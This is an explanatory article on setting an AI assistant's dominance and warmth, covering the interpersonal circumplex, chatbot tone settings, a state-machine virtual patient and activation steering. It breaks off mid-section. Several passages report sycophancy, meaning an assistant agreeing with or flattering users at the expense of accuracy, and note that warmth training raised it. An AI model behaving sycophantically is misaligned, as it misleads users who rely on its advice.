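# Making an AI assistant more dominant or more warm: methods, measurement and effects on its behaviour

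## What do dominance and warmth mean in a conversation?

Dominance and warmth are two dimensions that psychologists use to describe how one person behaves towards another. Dominance is how far a speaker takes the lead, asserts and directs, as opposed to deferring. Warmth is how friendly and caring a speaker is, as opposed to cold or hostile. Psychologists worked both out for people, in therapy groups and later in marriages and laboratory discussions. Researchers now apply them to conversational language models, the systems behind AI assistants, whose style a developer can change on purpose. Much of the literature calls the two dimensions agency and communion. ("Agency" in this sense has nothing to do with whether an AI system can act on its own, for instance by browsing the web.)

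Style is easiest to see when the content stays the same. Suppose a user writes to an assistant, "I'm quitting my job on Friday. I have no savings and nothing else lined up." The four replies below all advise the user not to resign on Friday, to save three months of expenses first, and to apply for other jobs this week while still earning a salary.

| Style | Reply |
|---|---|
| Dominant and warm | "I'm really glad you told me before Friday. That job has clearly worn you out. Don't resign yet. We're going to get three months of expenses saved first, and you're going to apply for other jobs this week, while you still have a salary." |
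| Dominant and cold | "Don't resign on Friday. Save three months of expenses first. Apply for other jobs this week, while you still have a salary." |
| Submissive and warm | "That sounds exhausting, and I'm so sorry. You know your situation far better than I do, but might it be kinder to yourself not to resign on Friday? Perhaps you could save three months of expenses first, and apply for other jobs this week while you still have a salary." |
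| Submissive and cold | "It's not really my place to say. Not resigning on Friday might be an option. So might saving three months of expenses first, and applying for other jobs this week while there's still a salary. I have nothing to add." |

The imperatives and the phrase "we're going to" express dominance. The remarks about the user's state express warmth and add nothing to the advice. The dominant and cold reply is curt but not rude. It still counts as cold because the term covers everything from a lack of friendliness to open hostility.

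### The interpersonal circumplex

The interpersonal circumplex is a circular map of interpersonal styles, with dominance as the vertical axis and warmth as the horizontal one. It goes back to the American psychoanalyst Harry Stack Sullivan, who by 1948 was sketching interactions between two people as sets of arcs. *An atlas of personality, emotion and behaviour* recounts that after Sullivan's death a group at the Kaiser Foundation, including Timothy Leary, made these ideas measurable, and that Leary's 1957 book *Interpersonal Diagnosis of Personality* made the circle widely known. Gaines, Panter and colleagues (1997) report that Leary's traits were spaced less evenly around the circle than the theory required, with some pairs too close together and others too far apart, whereas the psychologist Jerry Wiggins found nearly even spacing for a revised set of traits published in 1979.

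Wiggins's version has eight regions, or octants, which run counterclockwise from pure warmth. The names and angles below follow *A Brief Assessment of the Interpersonal Circumplex* (Markey and Markey, 2009). The everyday adjectives come from *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Meta dataset of more than 4,000 hours of filmed conversation. The dataset's designers used the same eight regions to write the participants' prompts.

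| Angle | Region | Everyday adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | Warm-agreeable | sympathetic, cooperative |
| 45° | Gregarious-extraverted | outgoing, friendly |
| 90° | Assured-dominant | confident, determined |
| 135° | Arrogant-calculating | arrogant, aggressive |
| 180° | Cold-hearted | insensitive, impolite |
| 225° | Aloof-introverted | distant, inhibited |
| 270° | Unassured-submissive | timid, lazy |
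| 315° | Unassuming-ingenuous | modest, accommodating |

A coarser division uses four quadrants. *Distant and Distressed*, a study of interpersonal problems in anxiety and depression, puts the warm-dominant style between 0° and 90°, cold-dominant between 90° and 180°, cold-submissive between 180° and 270°, and warm-submissive between 270° and 360°. Each of the four replies about the job falls in a different quadrant.

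A style's angle on the circle gives its type, and its distance from the centre gives its strength. In *Properties of the Continuous Assessment of Interpersonal Dynamics*, Hopwood, Harrison and colleagues (2020) give the example of a warm glance and a warm hug, which have the same angle but different distances from the centre. The label "arrogant-calculating" seems harsh for the curt reply in the second row because it describes only the reply's angle. The reply is mild, so it lies close to the centre, and an insulting reply would lie much farther out in the same direction.

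One can therefore write any style in two ways, as a pair of scores or as an angle and a distance. The conversion is school trigonometry:

- distance = √(warmth² + dominance²)
- angle = arctan(dominance ÷ warmth)

A reply that scores 3 for warmth and 4 for dominance, on scales from −5 to 5, has a distance of √(9 + 16) = 5 and an angle of arctan(4 ÷ 3), or about 53°, which is in the gregarious-extraverted region. Halving both scores reduces the distance to 2.5 but leaves the angle at 53°, so the reply has the same style in a milder form. If warmth is −3 and dominance is still 4, a calculator gives the arctangent as −53°. The point is on the cold side, so 180° must be added, which gives 127°, in the arrogant-calculating region. Because warmth and dominance are scored on separate scales, the possible scores form a square rather than a circle. A reply with the maximum on both scales therefore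 has a distance of about 7.1 and is more intense than a reply with the maximum on one and zero on the other, which has a distance of 5.

Questionnaires run the calculation from the other end. Markey and Markey asked people how well 32 short phrases, such as "Think of others first", described them, four phrases to each octant. They then combined the eight octant scores (Z, each standardised against the sample) by their angles (θ):

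- dominance = 0.3 × the sum of Z × sin θ
- warmth = 0.3 × the sum of Z × cos θ

An assured-dominant score counts fully towards dominance, since the sine of 90° is 1. A gregarious score counts about 0.7 towards both dominance and warmth, and a submissive score counts against dominance. Combining the octants also makes the scores more reliable. In the first sample, single octants had an average reliability of .64, compared with .85 for warmth and .86 for dominance.

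The circular arrangement predicts that neighbouring regions should correlate positively, regions at right angles should be unrelated, and opposite regions should correlate negatively. Markey and Markey tested 288 such predictions about which correlations should be larger than others, and 287 held in their first sample of 251 adults. The assured-dominant and warm-agreeable scores correlated at .01 in that sample and at −.09 in a second, so how dominant people say they are is almost unrelated to how warm they say they are. Because these are people's descriptions of themselves, the result does not guarantee that a developer can move a language model along one axis without moving it along the other.

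People in conversation are also usually mildly warm and slightly dominant, rather than at the centre of the circle. In a study by Hopwood and colleagues, trained observers rated filmed conversations on scales from −1,000 to 1,000, and the average was 102 for warmth and 42 for dominance. By the formulas above, that is an angle of about 22° and a distance of about 110. The average angle varied a good deal with the situation, from roughly 8° in collaborative tasks, which is almost pure warmth, to roughly 64° in discussions of a conflict. An assistant that scored zero on both axes would be somewhat colder than the people in those recordings.

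### Complementarity

Interpersonal theory also predicts that people tend to respond to warmth with warmth and to coldness with coldness, but to dominance with submission and to submission with dominance. Psychologists call this tendency complementarity.

Sadler, Ethier and colleagues (2009), in *Are We on the Same Wavelength?*, tracked warmth and dominance in 50 pairs of strangers, each a man and a woman. Each pair had twenty minutes to agree on the personality of a third person, based on stories that person had told about a set of pictures. Observers watched the last ten minutes once for each partner, using a joystick to move a dot around the axes of warmth and dominance as that partner's behaviour changed. A computer recorded the dot's position twice a second. In most pairs, the partners' warmth rose and fell together, while one partner's dominance rose as the other's fell.

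Hopwood and colleagues pooled those 50 pairs with five other samples, for a total of 603 pairs, including couples and mothers with their adolescent children. For each pair, they correlated the two partners' scores over time, after removing any steady trend across the conversation. The average correlation was .42 for warmth and −.52 for dominance. Warmth correlations were positive and dominance correlations negative in every sample and task, but their size varied. For dominance, they ranged from −.32 when mothers and children planned something fun to −.71 when married couples planned a vacation. The dominance correlation was slightly stronger in conflict (−.56) than in collaboration (−.49). Hopwood and colleagues had expected it to be weaker in conflict, reasoning that people in an argument push back instead of giving way.

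Complementarity has solid support for behaviour at the same moment, but the evidence for delayed effects is less consistent. *Spontaneous interpersonal complementarity in the lab* (2022) describes the earlier evidence as mixed, especially on dominance, and reports an experiment in which 182 strangers held discussions in pairs while raters scored them every ten seconds. Within the same ten seconds, complementarity appeared on both axes. Across a delay, the effect on dominance reversed: when one partner was more dominant, the other tended to be more dominant a little later.

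The reversal matters more for typed chat than for spoken conversation. Two people in a room act on each other continuously, and some of the same-moment opposition may arise because only one of them can speak at a time. In chat, each message answers an earlier one, so the delayed effect is the closer analogue, even if ten seconds of speech is a poor match for a message. On this evidence, it is reasonable to expect a user or an assistant to respond to warmth with warmth. There is less support for expecting them to respond to dominance with submission. Both expectations rest on studies in which all the participants were human.

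The evidence that complementary conversations are better is mixed. *Spontaneous interpersonal complementarity in the lab* found that people who complemented their partners more were better liked and performed better in the discussion. In reviewing other work, Hopwood and colleagues cite some studies that link complementarity to better interactions, one that found no link with their quality, and one that linked it to negative interactions. A designer therefore has more reason to expect that an assistant that complements its users will feel human than that it will help them.

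### Traits that resemble warmth and dominance

Experiments on language models use several terms that are similar in meaning to dominance or warmth but not identical, so a result about one term does not necessarily apply to another.

Extraversion and agreeableness come from the Big Five, the standard model that describes personality with five broad traits. *The structure of interpersonal traits* (McCrae and Costa, 1989) compared the Big Five with the interpersonal circle in 315 adults, using self-reports and ratings from peers and spouses, and concluded that extraversion and agreeableness define the circle. *On the relationship between circumplexes* (Yik and Russell, 2004) describes these two traits as a rotation of the dominance and love axes within the same space. Markey and Markey located extraversion at 43° and agreeableness at 317°, which makes extraversion a nearly equal blend of warmth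 and dominance, and agreeableness a nearly equal blend of warmth and deference. The fit is good but partial, with correlations of .74 and .65 between the traits and the circle. Telling an assistant to be "more agreeable" therefore means telling it to be both warmer and less dominant, and an experiment on agreeableness cannot show which of these changes produced an effect.

Politeness is narrower than warmth. A letter from a bank, for example, can be polite but cold. *Unifying the aspects of the big five, the interpersonal circumplex* (2013) split extraversion into assertiveness and enthusiasm, and agreeableness into compassion and politeness. In three samples, these four traits matched different octants of the interpersonal circle. Measures of affiliation, the wish for closeness that warmth expresses, fell between enthusiasm and compassion, and politeness lay outside that range.

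Competence comes from a different model, the stereotype content model, which social psychologists proposed in 2002 to explain impressions of people and groups. It pairs warmth, meaning whether someone means well, with competence, meaning whether they can carry out what they intend. Dominance concerns who leads. An excellent research assistant who waits for instructions is competent but submissive, and a bad manager may be dominant but incompetent. Competence and dominance are easy to confuse because many studies of AI systems use the stereotype content model. For example, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) uses prompts to steer a model on warmth and competence, and the prompts describe competence through intelligence, efficiency, skillfulness and confidence. Its results are useful for discussing warmth, but they are at best indirect evidence about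 dominance.

Confidence causes more confusion because the word is on both lists. Agrawal and colleagues use "confident" for the high-dominance region of the circle, but it can also mean the probability that a speaker assigns to being right. In the submissive replies about the job, "perhaps" and "might" defer to the user, but a reader could fairly take them to mean that the assistant is unsure whether saving first is a good idea. The four replies therefore give the same advice, but arguably with different degrees of certainty. A careful writer can defer without sounding unsure ("It's your decision entirely, and I'm almost sure that waiting is safer"), but a model told only to sound submissive may well hedge. Anyone who changes an assistant's dominance should check whether its expressed certainty changed too.

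Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It concerns what the assistant endorses, whereas warmth and dominance concern how it treats the user. None of the four replies is sycophantic, because each advises against the user's plan. A sycophantic reply would approve of quitting on Friday, and it could do so coldly: "Your reasoning is sound. Resign." Deference is also distinct from sycophancy, since an assistant can leave the decision to the user and still disagree about the facts. Although warmth and sycophancy are defined separately, they can occur together in practice. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised both error rates and sycophancy.

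### From a scripted character to a language model

Software used Leary's circle well before large language models. *deLearyous*, which Vaassen, Wauters and colleagues presented at a 2012 conference on games-based learning, describes a Dutch-language game for training communication skills. The player is a manager who has just announced that staff must pay for parking, and types freely to an employee, played by a 3D character. In one version, the employee starts out angry, in the cold-dominant quadrant, and the player has to move the employee to the warm-submissive quadrant. By the rules of complementarity, the player does this by being warm and dominant.

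The game handled content and style separately, as in the job example. A keyword matcher identified the player's argument, and a classifier estimated the player's position on the circle. The program used both to choose the employee's next statement from 111 that the designers had prepared. Each statement had a wording for every octant and a neutral one, so the employee could make the same complaint about parking in nine styles.

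Reading the player's style was the weak point. The classifier picked the right quadrant, or "neutral", for 55% of sentences, where random guessing would score about 24%. People also found the task hard. Four annotators placed 50 sentences without seeing the surrounding conversation, and any two of them agreed on the quadrant only 51% of the time and on the octant 36% of the time. These results are not directly comparable with the classifier's, because it also used the speakers' previous positions. Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions, which told annotators to treat task-oriented sentences as being on the cold side, a rule that makes nearly all plain advice cold. But much of it probably arises because a short sentence on its own often has no clear style, a problem that more computing power would not solve.

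A language model can word any content in any style, so nobody has to write nine versions of every line. A developer can control which style it uses in three places: the system prompt, the weights and the activations. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. It can describe the desired manner, and software can rewrite it between replies. In *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026) do this using a stored value for each axis. The weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model turns input into text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, changes them so that the style persists without an instruction. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a variant in *PsychAdapter*, adding a small set of new weights that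 feed personality scores into every layer of the model. They have used it to generate text for positions around the circle. The activations are the temporary numerical values that pass through the model as it writes. Activation steering shifts them in a direction that corresponds to, say, more warmth, without changing the weights.

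## How can a personality state set the style of each reply?

A personality state is a stored value on each axis that determines the style of the assistant's next reply. In the simplest case, someone sets fixed values once, as when a developer writes "be friendly and let the user decide" into a system prompt or a user picks "Friendly" from a menu. More elaborate systems recalculate the values after every message. Both approaches steer the language model entirely through text it reads before replying, without changing the model itself.

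### Tone settings in current chatbots

Of the major chatbots in late 2026, ChatGPT comes closest to offering a warmth axis. Its users can set warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists to More, Default or Less. OpenAI announced these controls on 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes the warmer setting as sincere, kind and friendly, and the cooler one as more neutral in tone, with replies just as long and complete. The warmth settings therefore range roughly from neutral to friendly, leaving out the hostile half of the horizontal axis.

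OpenAI evidently wants the content to stay the same, as in the four replies about quitting a job, but its own examples differ slightly. It illustrates both settings with tips for a job interview. The warm version recommends preparing a few strong stories, practising out loud and showing curiosity about the team. The neutral version also recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics. These are only illustrations, but a user who received the warm reply would miss those two pieces of advice.

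OpenAI also lists six preset personalities for ChatGPT besides the default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Several combine a level of warmth with a level of dominance. Friendly is warm and chatty but aims to help users reach their own decisions, which suggests high warmth and fairly low dominance. Candid pairs blunt feedback and clear next steps with encouragement, so it is both warm and dominant. Efficient gives only direct answers, much like the curt reply about the job. These placements rest on OpenAI's descriptions, not on measurements of the replies. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message. The Efficient reply begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." The Candid reply begins, "Probably, yeah—and that's not a criticism, it's human." Both then explain that an hour without a reply means little. ChatGPT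 has no menu for making it more assertive without changing its warmth, so a user who wants that would have to write an instruction.

A preset governs how ChatGPT converses, but when a user asks for an email draft or code, the task determines the tone. Saved memories, custom instructions and remarks during the chat can also weaken or override the preset.

Amazon builds the personality styles of its assistant Alexa+ on five dimensions: expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humour. Emotional openness, which runs from reserved to enthusiastic, is close to warmth. Directness, which runs from diplomatic to blunt, is the closest to dominance, but the match is loose because a speaker can bluntly say they don't want to make a decision.

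Microsoft (2025) introduced "real talk", a style for its Copilot assistant that challenges assumptions with care and adapts to the user's manner. Windows Latest (2026) reported in March that Microsoft had discontinued the style, which launched in January, and that the company said it had always intended the style as an experiment.

Anthropic and Google rely more on instructions that users write. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* explains that Claude is losing its Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets, none of which was mainly about warmth or dominance. Styles that users created become "skills", which they can enable and then call up with a typed command. Users can also describe the tone they want in standing instructions for a whole account or a single project, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*. Google offers similar instructions for Gemini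 in Workspace, its office software, and its *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions* gives the example of asking for a "professional but enthusiastic tone". These instructions first applied in Docs, and Google extended them in September to Drive, Chat, Slides, Sheets and Gmail, according to *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps* (2026).

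Free text is more flexible than a menu because a user can address both axes, for example by writing "take the lead more, but stay friendly". But it has no scale, so two users who both write "be more assertive" may want quite different amounts of assertiveness, and neither can tell how far the model will go.

### A state that changes with every message

With a fixed personality setting, an assistant responds in the same manner to a furious user and a cheerful one. Pielage and colleagues needed the manner to change because they were building a virtual patient for medical education. The patient, Herr Schneider, is frustrated because a clinic has postponed his appointment several times at short notice. The user plays the staff member who answers him in a German-language chat. The assistant plays the patient, so making it more dominant makes the patient more demanding.

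Each message from the user sets off five steps:

1. An analyser, which is a model that scores a message for dominance or warmth, gives the message a score from 0 to 10 on each axis.
2. The scores update a model of the user, which holds the user's current state on each axis.
3. The user model updates the patient's state on each axis.
4. The patient's state on each axis selects a written instruction.
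5. The software joins the two selected instructions to a fixed description of the role. Together they form the system prompt, and a language model writes the patient's reply.

In the study, GPT-4.1 mini scored the messages and GPT-4.1 wrote the replies. Scoring adds two model calls per message, one for each axis. The last step adds no calls, because the reply model would need a system prompt anyway.

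The analyser is an ordinary language model with a short prompt. For dominance, the prompt defines 0 as very submissive and 10 as very dominant, and gives "No, you do it like that!" as an example of a 10. For warmth, 0 is very hostile and 10 is very friendly, and "I hate you!" is an example of a 0. Pielage and colleagues wrote these prompts in English, although the messages were in German, because language models have seen more English in training. They scored whole messages because this worked better in preliminary comparisons than scoring separate sentences, across which the signs of style are unevenly spread. The scores are still rough, and any errors carry into the later steps.

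The framework can skip the user model in step 2 and feed each score straight into the assistant's state, but the user model reduces the effect of a single odd message. Someone who has been friendly for ten minutes and then types "No." has probably not turned hostile, but that message alone might get a hostile score.

Each axis has five states: very low, low, neutral, high and very high. The patient can therefore be in any of 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, although the developers had to write only ten instructions, five for each axis. They chose five states as a compromise between having enough variety and keeping the states noticeably different. In paraphrase, the instructions for the ends of each axis are:

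| Axis | Very low | Very high |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Stay very reserved. Make no decisions and give no clear opinion. Ask the other person to lead, and do not raise dissatisfaction directly. | Take the lead. Question the other person's last suggestion, and set conditions or make a demand. Draw clear boundaries, but stay respectful. |
| Warmth | Answer briefly and distantly, without small talk. Ask nothing unless it is essential, and be curt if necessary. | Be open, cordial and empathetic. Show appreciation or relief, add a short personal note, and offer cooperation. |

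Every instruction in the study opens with "In your next message", which ties it to a single reply. Pielage and colleagues also provide a more general set that describes a lasting character. Its dominant extreme is harsher, with a character who interrupts when he feels unheard and states his views confrontationally. The study's version still calls for demands but also for respect, so its "very high" dominance is milder than the label might suggest. Some of the warmth instructions also affect who takes the initiative.

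The fixed role description supplies everything that should not change, such as the patient's name, the time of year and the reason for the chat. It limits replies to one to three sentences and forbids insults, threats and invented personal details. It also sets some of the style, with phrases for being firm, such as "I need a reliable solution today", and phrases for signalling cooperation. If the patient's state drops to very low dominance, the system prompt contains both an instruction to avoid clear opinions and a role description that encourages the patient to ask for the earliest appointment, and the language model has to reconcile them.

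It is harder to tell why the patient, Herr Schneider, softens because the role description tells him to cooperate once someone makes a usable offer, whatever his state. The neutral warmth instruction also tells him to be friendly if the other person is friendly, so some adaptation happens within a single state. If a member of staff is kind and finds him an appointment, he might become friendlier even without the state machine. A comparison using the same role description and a frozen state would separate the effects of these instructions from those of changing state.

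### How the next state is chosen

A state machine controls the personality state. It is always in exactly one of a fixed list of states and follows a rule for moving to the next. Pielage and colleagues combine two standard kinds. In a Moore machine, the output depends only on the current state, so here each state has one instruction. In a probabilistic automaton, the rule gives a probability for each possible next state, and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities. The two axes have separate machines that do not affect each other.

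The rule is a weighted sum of four probability distributions, each of which spreads a total of 1 over the five states:

- probability of each next state = (w_d × D) + (w_c × C) + (w_q × Q) + (w_o × O)

| Distribution | Where it puts its probability | Weight for the patient | Weight for the user model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, default state | Around the state in which the axis started | 0.1 | 0.1 |
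| C, current state | Around the state the axis is in now | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q, previous probabilities | Where the last update left it | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| O, outside influence | For the patient, on the user's state probabilities; for the user model, on the state that matches the latest message | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The weights add up to 1, so the result is again a set of probabilities. Raising w_d makes the assistant return to its original style more often. Raising w_c makes it more likely to keep its current style instead of switching back and forth between replies. Raising w_q gives the earlier conversation more influence, so a change of behaviour takes longer to have its full effect. Raising w_o makes the assistant's style respond faster to the user.

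A fixed tone setting is a special case of this formula. If a developer sets w_o to zero and keeps D and C very narrow, the assistant starts in its default state and stays there. A developer who wants the assistant to be nearly always friendly but adapt slightly can set w_o a little above zero.

D and C are normal distributions (bell curves) centred on the default and current states. Their spread, σ, determines how much probability the neighbouring states receive. σ was 0.1 for the patient and 0.6 for the user model. If σ is in units of one state, the patient's nearest neighbouring state is ten standard deviations away and receives almost no probability. The user model's distribution, when centred on the middle state, gives that state about two thirds of the probability and each neighbour about a sixth.

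The software copies the user's warmth distribution to the patient but mirrors the dominance distribution, reversing the order of its states so that very high becomes very low, high becomes low, and neutral stays neutral. A friendly user makes a friendly patient more likely, and a commanding user makes a submissive patient more likely. Because the rules build in this complementarity, the patient's side of the pattern is not evidence that language models show complementarity by themselves. Copying warmth fits the evidence from human conversation better than mirroring dominance does. In the experiment with 182 strangers described earlier, one partner's dominance tended to raise the other's after a short delay.

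Copying the user's warmth makes sense for training, since the learner discovers that courtesy works. In customer support, which Pielage and colleagues name as another possible use, the same rule would make the assistant colder towards angry customers. A developer could keep the rest of the method but hold warmth constant, or let the assistant copy the user's warmth without ever becoming colder than neutral.

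A single message has little influence on the patient's next state. The user model calculates the user's state probabilities with the same formula but without the current-state term, so the remaining weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 are rescaled to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The latest message accounts for 40% of these probabilities, which in turn account for 10% of the patient's next state, so the message's direct share is 4%. If a previously neutral user sends one extremely kind message, the chance that the patient is very warm in the next reply rises by only about four percentage points.

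Unlike the patient model, the user model always moves to the most probable state instead of drawing one at random, because Pielage and colleagues wanted it to track the user and not to explore. Their parameter table has the two reversed, with the patient as the deterministic one, but this is probably a mistake. With these weights, a deterministic patient would start in his default state and never leave it, because that state would always keep at least 0.6 of the probability, yet the patient's state did change in the study.

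The developers chose all these values by hand, judging which ones led to natural interactions, and they leave calibrating them on real conversations to future work. The weights so far describe one workable virtual patient, so they shouldn't be read as estimates of how fast people change their manner.

### One update, worked through

Suppose Herr Schneider's default state is very high dominance, and he is still in it. His previous probabilities are all on that state too. The user has been neutral throughout, neither taking the lead nor deferring. To keep things simple, the following calculation treats each narrow distribution as a single state.

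| Distribution | State | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Default state | Very high | 0.1 |
| Current state | Very high | 0.5 |
| Previous probabilities | Very high | 0.3 |
| Outside influence (the mirror image of neutral is neutral) | Neutral | 0.1 |

The total for very high dominance is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the total for neutral is 0.1. The software then picks the instruction for the next reply at random, using these totals as probabilities. It has a 90% chance of repeating the previous instruction, to take the lead and set conditions, and a 10% chance of switching to the neutral one, to make plain, factual statements without hard demands.

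When the patient moves, he always skips "high", the state in between. This is odd because Pielage and colleagues introduced the bell curves because, according to psychological theory, people move to neighbouring states more often than to distant ones. With a spread of 0.1, the curves are too narrow to have that effect. If the patient had the user model's spread of 0.6, the same calculation would give probabilities of about 0.78 for staying, 0.12 for moving to high and 0.10 for moving to neutral, so some of his changes would be gradual. However, he would also sometimes change his manner when the user had given him no reason to.

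A different type of user changes only the last row of the table. A very submissive user mirrors to very high dominance, so all four contributions fall on the same state and the patient is certain to stay there. With a very dominant user, the 0.1 falls on very low dominance, so there is a one in ten chance that a patient who has just been making demands will use the next message to ask the user what to do. Few real patients change that abruptly.

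In the actual system, the user model has a wider spread, so even a consistently neutral user has a little probability on the states either side of neutral, and a small part of the 0.1 goes to those states.

After the draw, the software stores new probabilities for the next update. It drops the current state's weight and rescales the other three to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Very high dominance gets 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 and neutral gets 0.2. These figures are the same whichever state the software drew, so the user's neutral manner affects the next update even when the patient's style has not changed. These effects can add up over several messages.

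### Adapting to the user's traits

Another turn-by-turn design, which its developers tested in simulation and published in August 2026, uses the user's lasting personality instead of their momentary manner. After every user message, a language model estimates where the user falls on each of the Big Five traits, based on the whole conversation so far. The system scores a trait +1 or −1 only if its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise scores it 0.

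The design then uses the Zurich Model of Social Motivation, a psychological theory that links behaviour to needs for security, stimulation (called "arousal" in the model) and closeness to others. A table converts each trait into an instruction. An agreeable user gets warmth, empathy and collaboration, while a disagreeable one gets a neutral, matter-of-fact manner. An extraverted user gets an energetic, sociable tone, and an introverted one gets a calm tone with room to reflect. The system adds the instruction for each non-zero trait to the prompt. If two instructions conflict, the one that serves security takes priority.

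This system also uses a state machine, but to organise the steps of estimating, instructing and replying. The assistant has no personality state of its own that changes at random. The same estimate of the user always leads to the same instructions, and the log shows which trait produced each instruction. When the evidence on a trait is weak, the system does not adapt to it, whereas in Herr Schneider's system every score has some influence, even if the message had no clear style. Not adapting seems better for short messages such as "Okay".

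The two designs also respond differently to a dominant user. Extraversion includes dominance as well as warmth, so the Zurich design probably matches some of an extravert's dominance, whereas the virtual patient would respond to it with submission. Neither approach has been shown to serve users better, and the Zurich design cannot be used to test this because it has no dominance axis.

Its results come entirely from simulated users. In the main test, GPT-4 played users with either all five traits high or all five low, and another GPT-4 model judged the replies. The judge found that the adaptive assistant met the user's personality needs in all 60 of its replies, against 5 of 60 for an assistant with a fixed supportive style. That gap is weak evidence of better quality, because the judge was largely checking whether the assistant had adapted, and only one of the two had instructions to do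 so. The system was also much less accurate with more realistic, mixed profiles, identifying the right value for a trait 58% of the time, compared with 83% for the extreme ones. In most of the errors, it did not commit to either high or low. Judges from three other model families still preferred the adaptive replies on the same measure. Without human users, the test cannot show whether people would like the adaptation or even notice it.

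### Do users want a style that changes?

In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people used eight sliders, each with five positions, to adjust a chatbot's personality while they talked to it. The sliders set traits that earlier research had derived for the language model GPT-3. Warmth and dominance were not among them, but "decency" and "engagement" are loosely related to warmth, and "subservience" resembles low dominance. Each position had a written definition, and the software put the current settings into the prompt with every message. This is similar to the last two steps of the virtual patient, except that a person chooses the state instead of the analyser and the formula.

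The participants discussed three situations with the chatbot: a stressful week of deadlines, a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich, and a team project with difficult colleagues. Their preferred settings differed between tasks, but preferences for engagement, serviceability and decency were common to all three. People also differed in how they used the sliders. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues describe some patterns of adjustment as steady and others as adaptive or reactive. Participants valued the control, saw the chatbot as more humanlike and reported trusting it more.

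This is evidence against using a single style for every purpose. It is weaker evidence for changing the style during a conversation, since much of the variation was between tasks, and a user could handle that by choosing a different preset for each task. The steady pattern also suggests that some people mostly leave a setting alone once they find one they like. The study's rules also influenced these patterns, because participants could set all eight sliders before a conversation but then move only one per turn, which ruled out sudden changes of personality.

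The study also does not show that people want a system to adapt by itself. The participants made every change and knew what they had changed, and some of the trust they reported may have come from that control, which automatic adaptation removes. If an analyser mistakes a hurried message for a hostile one, an assistant that copies the user's warmth may become cooler, and the user will not know why. Greater trust is also not always a benefit, because users may trust a congenial assistant more than the quality of its answers justifies.

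A system could combine the two by letting the user choose the default state and limit how far the assistant may move from it. It could also show the user the current state. Pielage and colleagues built such a display for developers, which plots the user and the assistant on the interpersonal circle and marks the states that each may move to next. The participants in their study saw only the chat.

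## Can the style be set inside the model instead of in its instructions?

The state machine behind the virtual patient affects the language model only through text, which the model has to interpret. A developer who runs the model on their own computers can also set the style more directly, by changing the activations while the model writes or by training the style into the weights.

### How activation steering works

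A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To choose the next one, it passes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers for every token. These lists, each thousands of numbers long, are the activations. Many traits correspond at least roughly to a direction in them, so that shifting the numbers that way makes, say, warm wording more likely. A developer can find and use such a direction in three steps:

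1. Collect warm and cold replies to the same messages, run them through the model, and record the activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of each reply.
2. Subtract the average for the cold replies from the average for the warm ones. The difference is the steering vector.
3. While the model writes a new reply, add a multiple of this vector to the activations at that layer.

In symbols, with α for the strength:

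- v = mean activation on warm replies − mean activation on cold replies
- new activation = old activation + α × v

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two warm replies give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two cold replies give (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average (2, 3). The steering vector is (5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1). If the model's activation at some point in a new reply is (2, 2), adding the vector at a strength of 1 moves it to (5, 1), close to the warm examples. A strength of 0.5 moves it half as far, to (3.5, 1.5), and a strength of −1 moves it to (−1, 3), past the cold examples. A strength of 10 would move it to (32, −8), which is far from any activation the later layers received in training, and the model would probably write gibberish.

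The usable range of strengths differs between models and has to be found by trial. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Gemma-3-12B's replies stayed coherent even at the strength that brought out a persona most fully. But in a study of the Big Five personality traits, described below, Llama 3.3 70B wrote nonsense above a fairly low strength.

The vector captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of replies. If the warm replies are also longer or agree with the user more often, steering with the vector will tend to make the model's replies longer or more likely to agree too. Matching the two sets closely helps, but some traits overlap inside the model even then. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that the vectors for warmth and sycophancy are correlated.

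Chen, Arditi and colleagues extended the technique to character traits in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes the largely automatic procedure. For each trait, a language model writes 20 questions, five instructions to show the trait and five to show its opposite. Pairing every question with every instruction gives 100 prompts for the trait and 100 for its opposite, and ten replies to each prompt give 1,000 replies per side. Heyman and Vandeputte also used judge models to discard incoherent replies and those that didn't follow the instruction. Nobody has to write example replies by hand, but the method fails if the model refuses to act out the trait, because the vector is computed from the difference between the two sides.

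Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into many small components, then adjusts the components that track a trait. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) found this most reliable for conscientiousness and neuroticism, and less reliable for extraversion and agreeableness, the two traits that define the interpersonal circle.

### Steering with a single neuron

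In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) tried to create a chat character they call a "distant crush", who is sometimes warm and sometimes guarded, by changing just one neuron in the small model Qwen3.5-4B. A neuron here is one of the 9,216 intermediate numbers that each of the model's 32 layers computes for every token, so the model has about 295,000 neurons.

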